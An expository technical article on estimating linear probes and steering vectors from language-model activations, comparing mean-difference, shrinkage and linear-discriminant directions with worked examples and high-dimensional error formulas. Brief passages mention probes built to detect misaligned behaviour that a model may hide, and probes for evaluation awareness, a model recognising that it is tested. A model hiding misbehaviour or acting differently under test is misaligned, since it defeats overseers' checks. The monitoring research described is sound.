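# Choosing estimators for linear probes and steering vectors when dimension exceeds examples

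## The three estimators and the shortage of examples

A linear probe is a direction in a language model's internal state along which a researcher reads a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the internal state to change what the model writes. Researchers estimate both from labelled examples. The simplest estimate is the difference between the average states of the two classes of examples. Whitened estimates also correct for how states vary within each class, an idea that goes back to Ronald Fisher's 1936 discriminant analysis. This correction needs a lot of data, but researchers often have only hundreds of labelled examples for internal states with thousands of dimensions.

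### From prompts to two clouds of points

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of d numbers for every token. This list is called the activation, written h, and is a point in d-dimensional space. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, d is 4,096.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used this model and built the examples from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in one pair ask whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and offer two lettered options. The positive prompt ends with the letter for the immediate payment, and the negative prompt ends with the letter for the delayed one. Braun ran both prompts through the model and recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer letter. Repeating this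 for 250 questions gives 250 positive and 250 negative activations, each with 4,096 dimensions.

Prompts that differ only in the answer form a contrastive pair, in the terms of Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Pairs are convenient but not necessary. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with collections of true and false statements, for instance about which country a city lies in, and took the activation at the punctuation mark that closes the sentence. Either way the researcher ends up with two labelled clouds, and the vector from the centre of the negative cloud to the centre of the positive one is the mean difference, δ. (For paired data, averaging the 250 pairwise differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages.)

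Used as a probe, a direction w turns each activation h into a single score w·h, found by multiplying w and h entry by entry and adding the products. Used as a steering vector, it shifts h to h + αw, where α sets the strength, and the remaining layers compute from the shifted activation. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used one mean difference per concept for both purposes. A direction that detects a concept well may not steer it well.

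### Spread and separation in a small example

Suppose d is 2 and each class has four examples. The negative activations are (−2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5). The positive activations are (0, 0.5), (0, 1.5), (4, 0.5) and (4, 1.5). Averaging each coordinate gives a mean of (0, 0) for the negatives and (2, 1) for the positives, so δ = (2, 1).

To describe the spread, subtract from every point the mean of its own class. The remaining deviations are ±2 in the first coordinate and ±0.5 in the second. Their average squares are the variances, 4 and 0.25. The average product of the two deviations is their covariance, which is zero here because a large first deviation goes equally often with a positive and a negative second one. The within-class covariance Σ is the matrix that holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. (With real samples the usual estimate divides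 by N − 2 instead of N, to allow for the two estimated means; the example divides by N to keep the numbers round.)

The cloud's variation along an eigenvector of Σ is uncorrelated with its variation in any perpendicular direction, and the matching eigenvalue is the variance along that eigenvector. In the example, the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25. In a language model, each eigenvector generally combines many coordinates.

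The separation d′ measures how well a probe tells the classes apart. It is the gap between the mean scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the score within a class:

d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

When w is the mean difference, (2, 1), the gap is 5 and the standard deviation is 4.03, so d′ is 1.24. When w is (0.5, 4), the gap is again 5, but the standard deviation falls to 2.24 and d′ rises to 2.24. The mean difference points mostly along the first axis, where the classes lie further apart but also spread much more widely, and the better probe gives that axis less weight.

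AUROC also measures separation, as the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The eight points form 16 positive–negative pairs, of which the mean difference ranks 12 correctly and the direction (0.5, 4) ranks 15. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the difference between a random positive and a random negative score has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

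### The working model: two Gaussian clouds of the same shape

The statistical theory assumes that positive and negative activations follow Gaussian (multivariate normal) distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance Σ. The two clouds of activations therefore have the same shape and orientation and differ only in position.

Under this assumption, the best probe scores an activation h by the logarithm of the ratio of the positive class's density at h to the negative class's. Both log densities contain the same term in hᵀΣ⁻¹h because the classes share Σ, so these terms cancel and leave (Σ⁻¹δ)·h plus a constant. The direction Σ⁻¹δ is the linear discriminant, or LDA. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score, linear or nonlinear, reaches a higher AUROC in this model. The separation along this direction is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),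 which for the eight points is √5, or 2.24.

Zhu and Khalili (2026) show in *WAQS* that when the two classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms remain and the best boundary is curved. They also note that if both covariances are the identity matrix, so that the clouds are round, the discriminant and the mean difference coincide. Whitening can therefore help a probe only to the extent that the clouds are not round. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) study three models with about 7 billion parameters and describe the within-class covariance of their activations as far from spherical.

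Real activations fit the Gaussian model only roughly. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that hidden states are mostly single-peaked and close to Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. Lee and colleagues tested both classes for normality in nine combinations of model and dataset, and rejected it every time. With thousands of examples, such a test detects even small departures, so the size of the departure matters more than whether the test rejects normality. Skewness was modest, staying within 0.55 of zero. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, ranged from −1.1 to +0.2, and the low end is close to the −1.2 of a uniform distribution.

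Assuming a single shared covariance is also a simplification. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a mixture of many local Gaussian regions, each with its own covariance. Those activations come from a broad text corpus, though, and a labelled dataset built from one prompt template covers a much narrower range. The Gaussian model is a reasonable guide to which estimator should perform best and why, but its exact numbers are less reliable.

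### One formula for three estimators

In practice nobody knows δ or Σ. Researchers replace them with the estimates δ̂ and Σ̂ computed from the examples, and a single formula then covers the estimators in common use:

w_λ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ̂

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. The directions for all values of λ make up the ridge family. The formula divides the component of δ̂ along each eigenvector of Σ̂ by e + λ, where e is its eigenvalue.

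- When λ is very large, the divisors are all nearly equal and the result points along δ̂. This is the mean difference.
- When λ is zero, the divisors are the eigenvalues themselves. This is the linear discriminant, provided that Σ̂ has an inverse.
- Values of λ in between give shrinkage: directions of large variance still count for less, but the very small eigenvalues no longer dominate.

The size of λ means little on its own, so Sadeghi and Becker measure it against the average variance τ, the mean of the diagonal entries of Σ̂. In their experiments, τ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A λ of 1 would be about 100τ in the Llama model, which gives nearly the plain mean difference, but would add negligible shrinkage in the Gemma model.

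The unit also connects the ridge form to the way statisticians usually write shrinkage, as a weighted average of Σ̂ and a round covariance with the same total variance:

(1 − γ)Σ̂ + γτI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ)

This matrix is a multiple of Σ̂ + λI, so it gives the same direction. The two parts have equal weight at λ = τ, and the identity part has a weight of 0.91 at λ = 10τ.

For the eight points, τ is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, and the three estimators compare as follows.

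| Direction | w | Separation d′ | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC if the classes were Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (very large λ) | (2, 1) | 1.24 | 12 of 16 | 0.81 |
| Shrinkage (λ = τ) | (0.33, 0.42) | 1.57 | 13 of 16 | 0.87 |
| Linear discriminant (λ = 0) | (0.5, 4) | 2.24 | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |

The table favours full whitening because the example takes the covariance as known.

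All three estimators are in use on language models. Marks and Tegmark proposed the mean difference as a probe, which they called mass-mean probing, and a second version that multiplies it by the inverse covariance. They recommended the second version only for new data from the same distribution as the training examples. A popular choice for shrinkage is the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which computes how much to shrink from the data. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses it in a classifier that distinguishes human-written from model-written text by its activations, because the covariance estimate may otherwise be ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimate cause large errors in its inverse.

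### Counting examples against unknowns

The mean difference has d unknown entries. The covariance is a symmetric d × d matrix, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct unknown entries, or 8,390,656 at d = 4,096. Braun's 500 activations contain about 2 million numbers, roughly one for every four unknowns in the covariance.

The shortage of examples makes Σ̂ imprecise and also limits its rank, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Σ̂ sums contributions from N deviation vectors, one per example, each measured from the average of the example's class. The deviations within a class therefore sum to zero, so the last one follows from the others. With two classes, at most N − 2 deviations are independent, so the rank of Σ̂ is at most N − 2. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, gives the general rule that with L classes the rank is at most N − L.

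With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, Σ̂ has at most 498 positive eigenvalues and at least 3,598 that are exactly zero. Inverting it would mean dividing by those zeros, so Σ̂ has no inverse and the formula is undefined at λ = 0. The zeros result from the small sample, and new activations from the same classes would vary in many of those directions. Any positive λ makes the calculation possible because the smallest divisor is then λ, but it adds no information about the directions with zero eigenvalues.

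Recent studies show how common the shortage is.

| Study and data | d | N used for estimation | Largest possible rank of Σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun, one behaviour | 4,096 | 500 | 498 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,000 | 998 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2,944 | 2,942 |
| Lee and colleagues, TruthfulQA | about 4,000 | about 3,300 | about 3,300 |
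| Lee and colleagues, HaluEval-Dialogue | about 4,000 | 16,000 | d |

The figures for Lee and colleagues count only the four fifths of the data used for training in each round of five-fold cross-validation. Their HaluEval data are an exception to the shortage, with 20,000 examples in all, but even there Σ̂ can be invertible without being accurate. Qu classifies texts using embeddings of 384 to 4,096 dimensions and treats ten or fewer examples per class as realistic, though some experiments use up to 30 to 50. Wu and colleagues use 144 training examples per concept. They average over every token in each example, which yields many more vectors, but tokens from the same text resemble each other and do not count as independent examples.

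More labelling does not always fix the shortage of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, study how to detect misaligned behaviour, which a model may show very rarely, either because training has mostly removed it or because the model hides it. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples together with 340 or 1,750 negatives. In the Gaussian model, the negatives help to estimate Σ, because both classes share it, but the estimate of the positive mean, and therefore δ̂, still depends on a handful of activations.

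Whitening with the true covariance Σ never lowers a probe's separation on Gaussian classes, and for the eight points it nearly doubles the separation. Errors in the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the estimate Σ̂ reduce this gain and can outweigh it. The choice of estimator therefore depends on whether correcting for covariance raises separation more than these errors lower it.

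## Deciding whether the direction is for reading or for steering

Even with unlimited examples and exact knowledge of δ and Σ, a researcher would have to choose between the mean difference and the discriminant, because probes and steering vectors have different goals. A probe should give the two classes clearly different scores, while a steering vector should change an activation of one class so that later layers process it like an activation of the other.

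### The best direction for reading

To find the probe w that maximises the separation d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw), let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and write u = Σ^½w and v = Σ^(−½)δ. Then w·δ equals u·v, and wᵀΣw equals u·u, so

d′ = u·v / |u| = |v| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between u and v. The cosine is largest when u points along v, which means that w points along Σ^(−½)v = Σ⁻¹δ. The maximum is |v| = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

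Marks and Tegmark describe the same result geometrically. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−½) makes each class's cloud of activations round, and the mean difference is then the best direction for separating them. The derivation uses only means and covariances, so Σ⁻¹δ maximises d′ even when the classes are not Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters for the stronger claim that no other score has a higher AUROC.

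Sadeghi and Becker note that the mean difference instead maximises the raw gap w·δ among all directions of length 1, regardless of how widely the scores spread within each class.

### The direction that carries one class onto the other

Steering by αw shifts the mean of the activations without changing their covariance. To move the negative class's mean to the positive class's mean, αw must equal δ, the difference between the two means, regardless of the covariance Σ. If the classes share a covariance, this shift also moves the whole negative distribution onto the positive one.

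*Representation Surgery* (2024) proves a more general version. The shift by δ changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, of all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that give one class the mean of the other. Equal covariances matter if the aim is to match the whole distribution. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) derives the map that turns one Gaussian into another while moving the activations least. This map is also the shift by δ when the covariances are equal, but otherwise it has to stretch and rotate the activations too, which no single steering vector can do.

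Both results concern the distribution of activations at one layer. Whether the model's output changes as intended depends on the later layers.

### Filters and patterns

Researchers who decode brain recordings had already encountered this difference. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the recording. A pattern describes the strength and sign of that signal in each channel.

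In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second channel contains no signal. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient has to recover the signal, so it needs the filter. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because it shows which channels contain the signal, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter's weights.

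The difference remains even when data are plentiful. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements, and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true signal pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76. Patterns computed from those weights correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99, and so did the covariance between each channel and the class label, which for two classes is proportional to the mean difference.

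To turn a filter w into its pattern, regress each coordinate of the activation on the score w·h. The slopes form the vector

a = Σₕw / (wᵀΣₕw),

where Σₕ is the covariance of all activations around their common mean. It contains the within-class covariance and a term for the distance between the classes: Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, with π the share of positive examples. Sadeghi and Becker insert the discriminant w = Σ⁻¹δ and obtain

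ΣₕΣ⁻¹δ = (1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ.

The factor in brackets is a number, so the discriminant's pattern points along the mean difference. In the earlier eight-point example, Σₕ has rows (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying it by the discriminant (0.5, 4) gives (4.5, 2.25), which is 2.25 times the mean difference (2, 1).

The conversion returns exactly δ only for the full discriminant. Haufe and colleagues show that with very strong shrinkage, the pattern tends towards the mean difference multiplied by the covariance. For the eight points, that product is (10.5, 1.5), which is much closer to the direction of the first axis than (2, 1) is. A researcher who wants the pattern should therefore subtract the class means directly rather than convert a shrunken probe. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept directions in neural networks. In its two-dimensional simulation,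 the pattern recovers the concept's direction, while the filter deviates from it.

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, uses a filter and a pattern in one formula. The method edits activations so that no linear classifier can predict a concept from them better than a constant guess, while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h − δ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

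where μ is the mean of all activations. The discriminant determines how much to subtract from each activation, and the subtraction itself runs along the mean difference.

### A truth direction and a nuisance direction

Marks and Tegmark illustrate the difference between reading and steering with hypothetical activations for true and false statements. Truth shifts the activations along one direction, while an unrelated feature spreads them along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first.

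For example, suppose the false statements centre on (0, 0) and the true ones on (3, 0), so that δ = (3, 0). The other feature, such as statement length, adds f·(1, 1) to each activation, where f has mean 0 and variance 4 in both classes. Independent noise adds a variance of 1 to each coordinate. The within-class covariance Σ then has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so the best probe, Σ⁻¹δ, points along (5, −4), which is 39 degrees away from the truth direction.

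Tilting helps because the two coordinates share the nuisance feature. Truth contributes 15 to both the tilted score, 5h₁ − 4h₂, and the untilted score, 5h₁, but each unit of f contributes only 5 − 4 = 1 to the tilted score, compared with 5 to the untilted one. Tilting therefore cuts the nuisance variance from 100 to 4, while the noise variance rises from 25 to 41. Separation rises from 1.34 to 2.24 and AUROC from 0.83 to 0.94. With less noise, the best probe would tilt further, towards (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the nuisance direction. If the nuisance direction were perpendicular to the truth direction, the best probe would not tilt.

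Now use the tilted direction for steering. Marks and Tegmark scale each steering vector so that adding it raises the probe score of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For (5, −4), this gives the shift (1.83, −1.46), which equals

1.10 · (3, 0) − 1.46 · (1, 1).

The shift changes truth by about the intended amount, but it also lowers the nuisance feature by 1.46, nearly three quarters of its standard deviation. In the example, the model would treat the statement as true and also as shorter than it is. The mean difference changes truth by exactly one step and leaves the nuisance feature unchanged.

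### The mean difference as a worst-case choice

In the toy example, truth is a single known direction. In practice, the researcher's labels may be noisy, and the model may rely on a related but different concept. In a post for the research organisation EleutherAI, Nora Belrose asks which steering direction is safest under this uncertainty.

Belrose assumes that the model computes its concept from the activation h through a linear predictor β·h + c, with β unknown. Adding a steering vector u to the activation changes the predictor's output by β·u. If the researcher knew β, the most effective steering vector of a given length would point along β. Because β is unknown, Belrose requires only that the predictor be admissible, meaning that its expected loss on the researcher's labels is lower than that of the best constant guess. The loss must be convex, and it must fall as a positive example's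 score rises and as a negative example's score falls. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both conditions.

By the first theorem, every admissible predictor satisfies β·δ > 0. Suppose instead that β·δ ≤ 0, so positive examples score no higher on average than negative ones. Replacing each score with its class mean cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class means with the overall mean cannot raise it either, because this never lowers the positive score or raises the negative one. The resulting constant guess does at least as well as the predictor, so the predictor is not admissible.

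A second theorem gives the converse. Any β with β·δ > 0 becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of c.

The third theorem follows from these two. A shift along δ moves every admissible predictor in the intended direction. For a shift u in any other direction, some β has a positive inner product with δ and a negative one with u, and that β is admissible by the second theorem. The mean difference is therefore the only direction that never moves an admissible predictor the wrong way.

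To show how much this protection matters in the truth example, the table compares a shift by δ with an equally long shift along the discriminant for five possible values of β. Each effect is a fraction of the gap between the classes' average β-scores, so an effect of 1 gives the average false statement the β-score of the average true one.

| β used by the later layers | Separation d′ along β | Effect of shifting by δ | Effect of shifting along the discriminant |
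|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −4) | 2.24 | 1 | 1.28 |
| (1, −1) | 2.12 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 1.34 | 1 | 0.78 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.16 |
| (1, 2) | 0.47 | 1 | −0.47 |

The discriminant backfires only in the last row, where β separates the classes poorly. In the first two rows, β separates them well and the discriminant is the stronger steering direction. A model that discounts nuisance variation as efficiently as a good probe would belong in those rows. The theorem makes the mean difference a sensible default when β is unknown, but it does not show that the mean difference is usually the strongest direction. It also guarantees only the sign of the effect, since an admissible β can have an arbitrarily small component along δ, in which case the shift has almost no effect.

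Admissibility also depends on how the researcher measures prediction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an informative AUROC even when the class means are equal. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both class means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. This can't happen if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, because AUROC then exceeds 0.5 exactly when the positive class has the higher mean.

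### When the later layers do not respond to the shift

Belrose's argument assumes that the model uses a predictor related to the labels. A researcher can find a large mean difference even if no later computation depends on it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a variable may be readable from the activations without causally affecting the output. In the theorem's terms, β·δ is then zero, β is not admissible, and steering along δ has no first-order effect at any strength.

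The filter–pattern distinction does not settle this, because a pattern describes how activations vary with the label, whereas steering requires knowing how behaviour varies with the activations. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that control brain activity directly, which require a model of the resulting behaviour. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) likewise gives different rules for stimulus-based and response-based experiments. The labels "true" and "false" describe the statement that the model processes, which is a stimulus, so the difference between the class means measures how the statement affects the activation. Only an intervention can show whether changing the activation affects the output, and how.

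A direction that separates the classes well still needs that test. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the whitened mean difference separated the classes best among the directions compared but steered poorly. The comparison did not include the plain mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested the assumption that only the component of a push along δ changes behaviour. This assumption predicted the steering effects well for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen. For sentiment in those two models, components perpendicular to δ also had an effect, as they would if β differed from δ. In Gemma, δ contained a large component that neither separated the classes nor steered.

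The linear predictor is an approximation, since the later layers are nonlinear, and it is most plausible for small shifts. A large shift can push activations into a range the model never produces on ordinary text, where β may be different.

### When the classes differ in more than the behaviour

The mean difference contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, wanted or not. In the truth example, suppose a nuisance feature is also one unit higher on average in the true statements. The mean difference becomes (3, 0) + (1, 1) = (4, 1), and steering along it raises the nuisance feature as well as truth.

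Whitening improves the probe here but does not fix the steering vector. The discriminant points along (16, −11), and the nuisance feature accounts for 9% of the gap between its class scores, compared with 29% for the mean difference. Used as a steering vector, (16, −11) overcorrects, lowering the nuisance feature by 1.2 units for every step of truth. Whitening helps the probe only because the nuisance feature varies within each class. If the feature had one value for every true statement and another for every false statement, the within-class covariance would not reflect it, and no estimator could separate it from truth.

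Haufe and colleagues draw the same conclusion for brain recordings, where analyzing the data cannot show whether two processes are inherently linked or linked only by the design of the experiment. The remedy is to change the examples. Marks and Tegmark suspected that their statements about cities mixed truth with association, since "Beijing" is more closely associated with "China" than with "Canada". They therefore added negated statements, in which the true sentence typically pairs a city with an unrelated country. If association contributes a vector c to the mean difference of the plain statements, it contributes roughly −c to that of the negated ones. With equal numbers of both, the contributions cancel in δ. Association then varies within each class, so whitening can reduce its weight in a probe.

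Comparing the original and negated statements also helps show how large the contamination is. If truth contributes a vector t and association contributes c, the two mean differences are t + c and t − c, and their dot product is |t|² − |c|². At layer 12 of Llama 2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found the two directions nearly perpendicular, as they would be if truth and association contributed equally. In earlier layers the directions were opposed, as they would be if association dominated, and in later layers they aligned.

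Even a slight imbalance can dominate the mean difference if it lies along a direction of large variance. Haufe and colleagues describe this effect in brain recordings, where artefacts can have large amplitudes but barely correlate with the task. Suppose an irrelevant direction has a standard deviation of 50 and the classes differ along it by a tenth of that, or 5. This adds more to the mean difference than a behaviour that shifts the activations by 3 along a direction of variance 1. Full whitening would divide the irrelevant component by 2,500 but also distort the proportions among all the other components. In the ridge family, λ = 100 reduces the irrelevant component to about 6% of the behaviour's, while directions with variances far below 100 nearly keep their proportions in δ. Partial shrinkage towards the mean difference can therefore suit steering as well as probing.

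## Estimating the difference of means and its error

Every direction in the ridge family uses the estimated mean difference δ̂, so an error in δ̂ affects all three estimators. For the plain mean difference, the error in δ̂ is the only source of error, and simple formulas describe how that error grows with the dimension and shrinks with the number of examples.

### Recording and pairing the examples

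Both class averages should use activations from the same layer and token position, because an activation also reflects the current token and the token that the model is about to predict. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from activations at the answer letter and from activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was as low as 0.07. The prompts also differed in other ways, but Braun suggests that choosing an answer requires different computations from continuing after it. If the positives came from one position and the negatives from the other, the difference between positions would enter δ̂. The difference between the letters A and B can also enter δ̂, so A should be the positive answer about as often as B.

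Pairing removes variation that both members of a pair share. Suppose the two prompts in pair i contain the same question, which contributes a vector sᵢ to both activations, and each activation also has an independent deviation of its own:

h₊ = μ₊ + sᵢ + e₊ and h₋ = μ₋ + sᵢ + e₋

The difference between the two activations for a question is δ + e₊ − e₋. The effects of the question's topic, length and wording cancel to the extent that they shift both activations equally. The pairwise differences average to δ̂, so the cancellation only requires that both classes contain the same questions.

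*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Each pair puts the same task text in two framings, one that announces a test and one that suggests ordinary use, and every pair uses the same two framings. The task text cancels within each pair, so the direction from a single pair has a cosine of 0.9925 with the full-set direction. On Manek's prompts, which vary more in wording, the cosine for a single item is only 0.138.

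### The error formulas

The estimated difference of means is δ̂ = δ + ε, where δ is the true difference and ε is the estimation error. With n independent examples per class, each class average has covariance Σ/n around its true mean. The covariances of the two averages add, so ε has mean zero and covariance (2/n)Σ.

When the examples are paired, the covariance of the error is D/n instead of (2/n)Σ, where D is the covariance of the pairwise differences. If the shared question accounts for half of the variance in every direction, D equals Σ, and pairing reduces the error as much as doubling the number of unpaired examples would.

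With unequal classes, the factor 2/n becomes 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, which is smallest for a fixed total when the classes are equal. Five positives and 1,750 negatives, within the range that Tyagi and Heimersheim studied, give about the same error as ten examples of each class. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a mean difference falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. But the theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, so it leaves out the error in their mean.

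The expected squared length of ε is the sum of its variances, (2/n) tr Σ, where the trace tr Σ is the total variance of the activations. When the error spreads over many dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to δ, so the squared lengths add:

‖δ̂‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² + (2/n) tr Σ

cos(δ̂, δ) ≈ ‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + (2/n) tr Σ)

For a probe, the relevant quantity is the separation on new activations. The mean scores of the two classes differ by δ̂·δ, which is about ‖δ‖². The within-class variance of the score is δ̂ᵀΣδ̂. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue e, the error has variance (2/n)e and a new activation has variance e, so this direction adds (2/n)e² to the variance of the score. Summing over all directions gives

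d′ ≈ ‖δ‖² / √(δᵀΣδ + (2/n) tr Σ²).

*Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models* (Aoshima and Yata, 2017) gives a fuller formula that does not require Gaussian data and includes the error in the threshold between the classes. For equal class sizes and a shared covariance, the variance it gives differs from the one used here by less than 2% at n = 64.

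### A worked case

When d = 4,096, n = 64, Σ = I and ‖δ‖ = 5, the error has an expected squared length of (2/64) × 4,096 = 128, compared with 25 for δ. The cosine between the estimate and δ is 5/√153, or 0.40, an angle of 66 degrees. The separation is 25/√153, or 2.02, and the AUROC is 0.92. If δ were known, the separation would be 5 and the AUROC 0.9998.

The probe still separates positive from negative examples well, even though the estimate δ̂ is mostly noise. The noise affects the scores of both classes alike, so it widens the two distributions without moving their means closer together.

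The same probe looks almost perfect on the training examples, where the gap between the class scores is ‖δ̂‖² = 153 instead of 25, which gives a separation of 12.4. The training separation would be about 11.3 even if δ were zero, so measuring how well the direction separates the classes requires held-out examples.

For steering, the angle between δ̂ and δ matters most when the researcher rescales the vector to a fixed length. At a cosine of 0.40, the rescaled vector pushes 40% as far along δ as the true direction would, and the rest of it pushes in an arbitrary direction. Without rescaling, δ̂ contains all of δ plus an error more than twice as long as δ.

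This error can do less harm than the angle suggests. If the later layers respond through a linear predictor β·h, the error changes the steering effect by β·ε. The standard deviation of this change, as a fraction of the intended effect, is √(2/n) divided by the separation along β. With n = 64 and a separation of 1, that is 18%, regardless of the dimension. The length the error adds to the vector is more of a concern when the response is nonlinear.

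*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as the number of contrastive examples grew, the raw difference between the classes shrank and steering improved. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets still worked at higher ones. This pattern fits the length formula. A small sample gives a longer vector with a larger share of noise, so the same multiplier adds more noise to the activations.

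A researcher who needs the true length can subtract the expected noise from ‖δ̂‖², as *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) does. In simulations with 2,048 dimensions of unit variance and 256 examples per class, true lengths of 3.0 and 0.5 gave uncorrected estimates of 5.00 and 4.03. The corrected estimates were 2.99 and 0.44.

### Total variance and squared variance

The cosine depends on the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, while the separation depends on the sum of their squares, so the two can behave very differently when a few directions hold much of the variance. Suppose the total variance in the worked case stays at 4,096, but ten directions hold half of it and δ lies among the rest.

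| Distribution of the variance | tr Σ | tr Σ² | Cosine | AUROC with δ̂ | AUROC with δ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.9998 |
| Half in ten directions | 4,096 | about 420,000 | 0.40 | 0.56 | above 0.9999 |

The angle is the same in both rows, but the probe in the second row is close to chance. Its small errors along the ten high-variance directions are multiplied by large deviations in every new activation. Whitening would reduce the weight of those directions, but it would introduce errors from the estimated covariance.

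Raudys (1998), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers*, expresses the effect through an effective dimension,

p* = ‖δ‖⁴ tr Σ² / (δᵀΣδ)².

If d∞ is the separation along the true mean difference, the estimate achieves

d′ ≈ d∞ / √(1 + 2p*/(n d∞²)).

When all variances are equal, p* equals d. The estimate loses about 30% of the separation when n = 2p*/d∞², which is 328 examples per class in the first row of the table and about 67,000 in the second.

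Two of Raudys's examples have 100 variables and an error rate of 3% with unlimited data. In one, every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.3, and δ points along the direction of largest variance. The effective dimension is 1.05, and five examples per class are enough for an error rate of 3.2%. In the other, slight negative correlations leave almost no variance along δ, and the error rate is still 49.7% with 200 examples per class. The number of coordinates alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many examples a probe needs.

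The variance in real data can be spread very unevenly across directions. In six gene-expression datasets that Aoshima and Yata examined, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 4% to 64% of a class's total variance, but for 27% to nearly 100% of tr Σ². When one direction dominates, their normal approximation for the score also fails, and the quality of a probe depends heavily on how the sample happened to fall along that direction.

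### Noise accumulation

In the worked case, the error in each coordinate of δ̂ has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the error vector over all 4,096 coordinates has length 11.3. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, call this noise accumulation. A coordinate on which the classes do not differ adds 2/n to the variance of the score without adding to the gap between the classes' scores.

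For Σ = I, one of their theorems gives the same separation formula as above, which implies that the mean difference is little better than guessing when ‖δ‖² is much smaller than √(2d/n). If ‖δ‖ were 2 in the worked case, the estimated direction would have an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.92 for the true direction.

Fan and Fan also simulated 4,500 features with 30 training examples per class. About 90 features differed between the classes, many of them only slightly. Their classifier weighted each feature's mean difference by the inverse of that feature's variance and ignored correlations. With all the features, it misclassified 25% of new examples. Using only the features with the largest t-statistics (mean differences divided by their standard errors) reduced the error rate to as low as 1.3%. Classifying along a randomly chosen direction gave an average error of 49.9%, no better than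 chance.

Without such selection, another estimator may not do much better. *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* (2010) shows that, in the worst case, classifiers based on class means can detect differences as small as any method can. If all coordinates differ by the same amount, the smallest detectable difference per coordinate is of order (nd)^(−1/4). This corresponds to ‖δ‖² of order √(d/n), the same threshold as above.

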